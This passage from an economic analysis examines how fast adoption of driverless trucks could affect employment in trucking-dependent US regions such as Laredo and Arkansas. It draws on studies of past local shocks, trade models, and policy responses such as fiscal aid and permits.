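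People other than the former factory workers took most of the new jobs, which were mainly in services such as shops, restaurants, medical care and schools. Women, graduates, ethnic minorities and immigrants gained the most. The former factory workers seldom moved away, so a place could gain jobs while a growing share of its older residents had none. A trucking region could recover in the same way, with new clinics and restaurants hiring younger people while former drivers struggled.

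The national loss can be smaller than the sum of local losses, because when factories in one region shrink, competitors in other regions can win some of their customers. Ugolini (2026) estimates that allowing for such effects reduces the estimated fall in manufacturing employment from Chinese competition by about 60%. In the robot study, the employment rate fell half as much nationally as locally, partly because people everywhere benefited from cheaper goods.

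The telephone operators are the most encouraging case, but mainly for young women who had not yet become operators and found work in offices and restaurants instead. Ten years after automation, women who had already been operators were more likely than similar women to have lower-paid jobs or no job. Telephone work was also only about 2% of young women's employment, and clerical work was growing quickly. The typical truck driver is in their mid-forties and may not have a similar occupation to move into.

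Bassler and colleagues warn against applying the results of one local shock to another. They compared several kinds of shock on the same scale and found that Chinese imports had little effect on annual employment growth or migration, while shifts in national demand for a region's industries had much larger effects on both. The disagreement with earlier work on China may be partly due to methods, since annual changes can miss damage that builds up over a decade.

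### Why trucking is different

Truck drivers are more spread out than miners. Even in Laredo, heavy truck driving provides about 5% of jobs, close to coal's average share in the affected Appalachian counties. In the most dependent tenth of those counties, coal provided more than 16.5% of jobs. Fast automation of trucking would therefore be a smaller shock to most places than the loss of a mine or a large factory.

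Long-haul drivers can also change employers without moving. A driver in rural Arkansas can work for a carrier in Tennessee, whereas a miner usually has to live near a mine. This helps drivers if one carrier or region automates first, but much less if the whole country automates at once.

Drivers also spend part of their income far from home. Suppose a long-haul driver earning the median wage of $58,640 spends $7,200 a year on the road, then takes a local delivery job paying $43,950 and spends it all near home. The driver's income falls by $14,690. Ignoring taxes and savings, highway towns lose $7,200 of that and the driver's home area loses the other $7,490.

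Something similar happened after several US military bases closed. Black and colleagues describe studies that found surprisingly modest damage to local economies. Retail sales sometimes rose, apparently because military retirees who had shopped on base began to use local stores.

The same dispersion makes job losses in trucking harder to see. When a mine closes, officials know which town needs help. But if 40 carriers each stop replacing drivers who leave, no single announcement alerts them, and the households that lose income may be spread across a dozen states.

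### Could driverless trucks move factories?

In the example so far, other industries stay where they are. Over decades, though, cheaper freight could change where firms make and store goods. A team at the University of Illinois has tried to estimate which states would benefit.

Dall'Erba, Ridley and colleagues (2024) presented early results from a gravity model in *The Impact of Driverless Truck on National and State-level Trade*. In this model, trade between two states depends on how much one produces, how much the other buys and how much it costs to move goods between them. They fitted it to freight data for the 48 contiguous states from 1997 to 2017, allowing for states' tendency to trade more with their neighbours. They then recalculated trade with transport costs 35% below their 2017 level.

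Domestic exports, meaning goods shipped within the country, rose by $3.9 trillion, or 64%. Texas gained $244 billion, Illinois $180 billion and New York $172 billion. Vehicles, electronics and machinery benefited most.

The team later published the study in the *Journal of Regional Science*. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Paper*, the states with the largest percentage gains in exports include Mississippi, Kentucky, Arkansas, Kansas and Iowa. California, Texas, Illinois and Pennsylvania have the largest gains in dollars. The summary does not list any states that lose exports. Taejun Mo, the first author, warns that some current transport hubs may lose their role and that less-travelled roads could deteriorate as trucks concentrate on the most efficient routes.

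The 64% figure is probably much too high for the driverless trucks now on offer. It implies that each 1% fall in transport costs raises trade by a little over 1%. By the same relationship, the 15% to 25% saving in the study for Aurora would raise trade by about 21% to 39%. Huang and Kockelman (2019), in *What Will Autonomous Trucking Do to U.S. Trade Flows?*, used a different model and estimated the 3.1% rise in ton-miles mentioned earlier. Value and ton-miles aren't directly comparable, but the forecasts differ so much that either is a weak basis for regional planning.

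More exports also don't necessarily mean more jobs. If Iowa sells more machinery to Texas and Texas sells more chemicals to Iowa, both states export more, but total production may hardly change.

Another model suggests that different regions would gain from automation. In *(Don't) Take Me Home*, Yang (2022) used freight prices and roadside inspection records to study how drivers' wish to get home affects freight rates. Yang estimated that carriers value starting a day at home at $93, about half a day's wage. Trucks therefore tend to work near the states where many drivers live. This makes shipping from California, which has many drivers, 9% cheaper than it would otherwise be, and shipping from Massachusetts, which has few, 9.6% more expensive.

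In Yang's simulation, driverless trucks lower average freight prices by 28.6%, and about a quarter of that fall comes from not having to take drivers home. Trucks move towards states with few drivers, and traffic grows most in the Northwest and Northeast. California's shippers lose an advantage over competitors in Massachusetts. The simulation assumes that costs per mile fall by 25% and that trucks can drive 22 hours a day, so its price forecast is optimistic.

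Both the Illinois study and Yang's compare the economy before automation with the economy after everything has adjusted, and neither gives a date for these changes. The Illinois study uses trade in 2017 as its starting point.

The delay between job losses and new jobs matters most for states such as Arkansas and Iowa, which depend heavily on truck driving and could also see large export gains. A carrier can park its human-driven trucks within weeks, but a manufacturer that wants to use cheaper freight has to choose a site, build a plant and hire workers. If drivers lose their jobs in 2035 and a factory opens in 2042, the state's economy may gain overall, but the factory will have opened too late to prevent the layoffs or the fall in local spending.

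### Does aid to places work?

State and local governments often respond to job losses by offering tax breaks to new employers, which are usually expensive for what they achieve. In a model cited by Bartik and Sotherland, a typical incentive brings 44 cents in benefits for each dollar it costs when the multiplier is 1.5. The benefits rise to $1.22 when the multiplier is 2.5, so overestimating the multiplier can make a poor incentive look worthwhile.

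A new job does more good in a place with high unemployment, where it is more likely to go to someone who would otherwise be out of work. *How Effects of Local Labor Demand Shocks Vary* (Bartik 2014) used data on metropolitan areas from 1979 to 2011 and found that an extra job brings two to three times as much social benefit in a depressed area as in a booming one. *Long-Run Effects on Employment Rates of Local Demand Shocks* (Bartik 2021) found that a commuting zone's overall employment rate rises more when new jobs go to its more distressed counties.

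A new employer doesn't necessarily hire the people who lost their jobs. Mansfield (2024) simulated boosts to local demand using millions of records of people changing jobs. In the short run, workers within 10 miles received only 6.6% of the gain in employment, and at least 62% went to people in other states. This is partly because workers who take new jobs often leave vacancies elsewhere. If so much of the benefit goes to other places, there is a good argument for federal rather than county funding.

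Enterprise zones, which give tax breaks to businesses in selected areas, also have a discouraging record. Black and colleagues cite several studies that found little or no effect on employment, perhaps because new businesses displaced existing ones. Autor and colleagues note that few researchers have tested whether aid to specific places reduces the harm from import competition. It is therefore still uncertain whether such aid would rescue a trucking region.

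There is stronger evidence for giving federal money to state and local budgets, at least during recessions. In *Does State Fiscal Relief during Recessions Increase Employment?* (2012), Chodorow-Reich and colleagues studied extra federal payments to states for the Medicaid health programme in 2009. Each additional $100,000 supported 3.8 jobs for a year, or one job for about $26,000. The money let states avoid cuts and tax rises while many workers were idle. The same aid would probably create fewer jobs in a region with little unemployment.

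Benefits paid to drivers also help the places where they live, because families spend much of the money locally. If 870 laid-off drivers each received the $7,300 that the old wage insurance programme might have paid in a year, the example county would gain $6.4 million. That would replace only about a tenth of the lost driving pay, but it would go directly to the affected households, and they would keep receiving it if they moved.

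Governments could also slow the change. The International Transport Forum suggested selling a limited number of temporary permits for driverless trucks and using the money to support displaced drivers. At $10,000 a year each, permits for the 112,500 driverless trucks needed to cover half of long-haul miles would raise $1.1 billion annually. That would help, but it is small compared with the $10 billion to $20 billion that 120,000 laid-off drivers would lose in total. The cap on permits would matter more than the revenue, because it could keep job cuts close to the rate at which drivers leave anyway.

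A permit system would delay cheaper freight. It would also have to be national, since drivers can lose routes outside their own state.

### When would it become a regional recession?

Fast adoption would usually do less damage than in the example county, which loses 60% of its drivers. If the driverless fleet doubled every year, the country would lose about 36% of today's long-haul driving jobs in less than two years during the mid-2030s. The table applies that percentage to different places, with a multiplier of 1.5 for local areas and 1.9 for Arkansas. The long-haul shares are assumptions, except the 27% national estimate.

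| Place | Drivers' share of jobs | Long-haul share of drivers | Total jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area with the national mix | 1.35% | 27% | 0.2% |
| Arkansas | 2.7% | 50% | 0.9% |
| Laredo | 5.0% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Laredo, if all drivers were long-haul | 5.0% | 100% | 2.7% |

An area where employment grows 3% a decade gains about 0.6% more jobs in two years. Most places could therefore lose their long-haul drivers and still grow. Employment in Arkansas would dip slightly, and a place like Laredo could have a recession, especially if few of its drivers drove local routes.

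Fast displacement could do much more damage if it came during a downturn. Carriers are most likely to lay off drivers during a freight slump, when local factories and warehouses may also be cutting jobs. *Employment Multipliers over the Business Cycle (2017)*, a World Bank paper on US counties, found that local multipliers were modest in the boom of 2002 to 2007 but large in the Great Recession. If Laredo lost 2% of its jobs to a national downturn and 1.4% to driverless trucks at the same time, the combined loss would be 3.4%, or more if the multiplier also rose.

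Other local conditions could push a region into recession. Robotaxis and warehouse robots might remove the jobs that displaced drivers would otherwise take. If house prices fell sharply, families who owed more than their homes were worth could find it hard to move. A county that lost tax revenue might lay off teachers and road crews.

Hershbein and Stuart studied US metropolitan areas since the 1970s and found that local job losses from recessions were extremely persistent, according to the American Economic Association. If driverless trucks helped cause a recession in Laredo, the city could still have fewer jobs long after freight recovered than it would have had otherwise.
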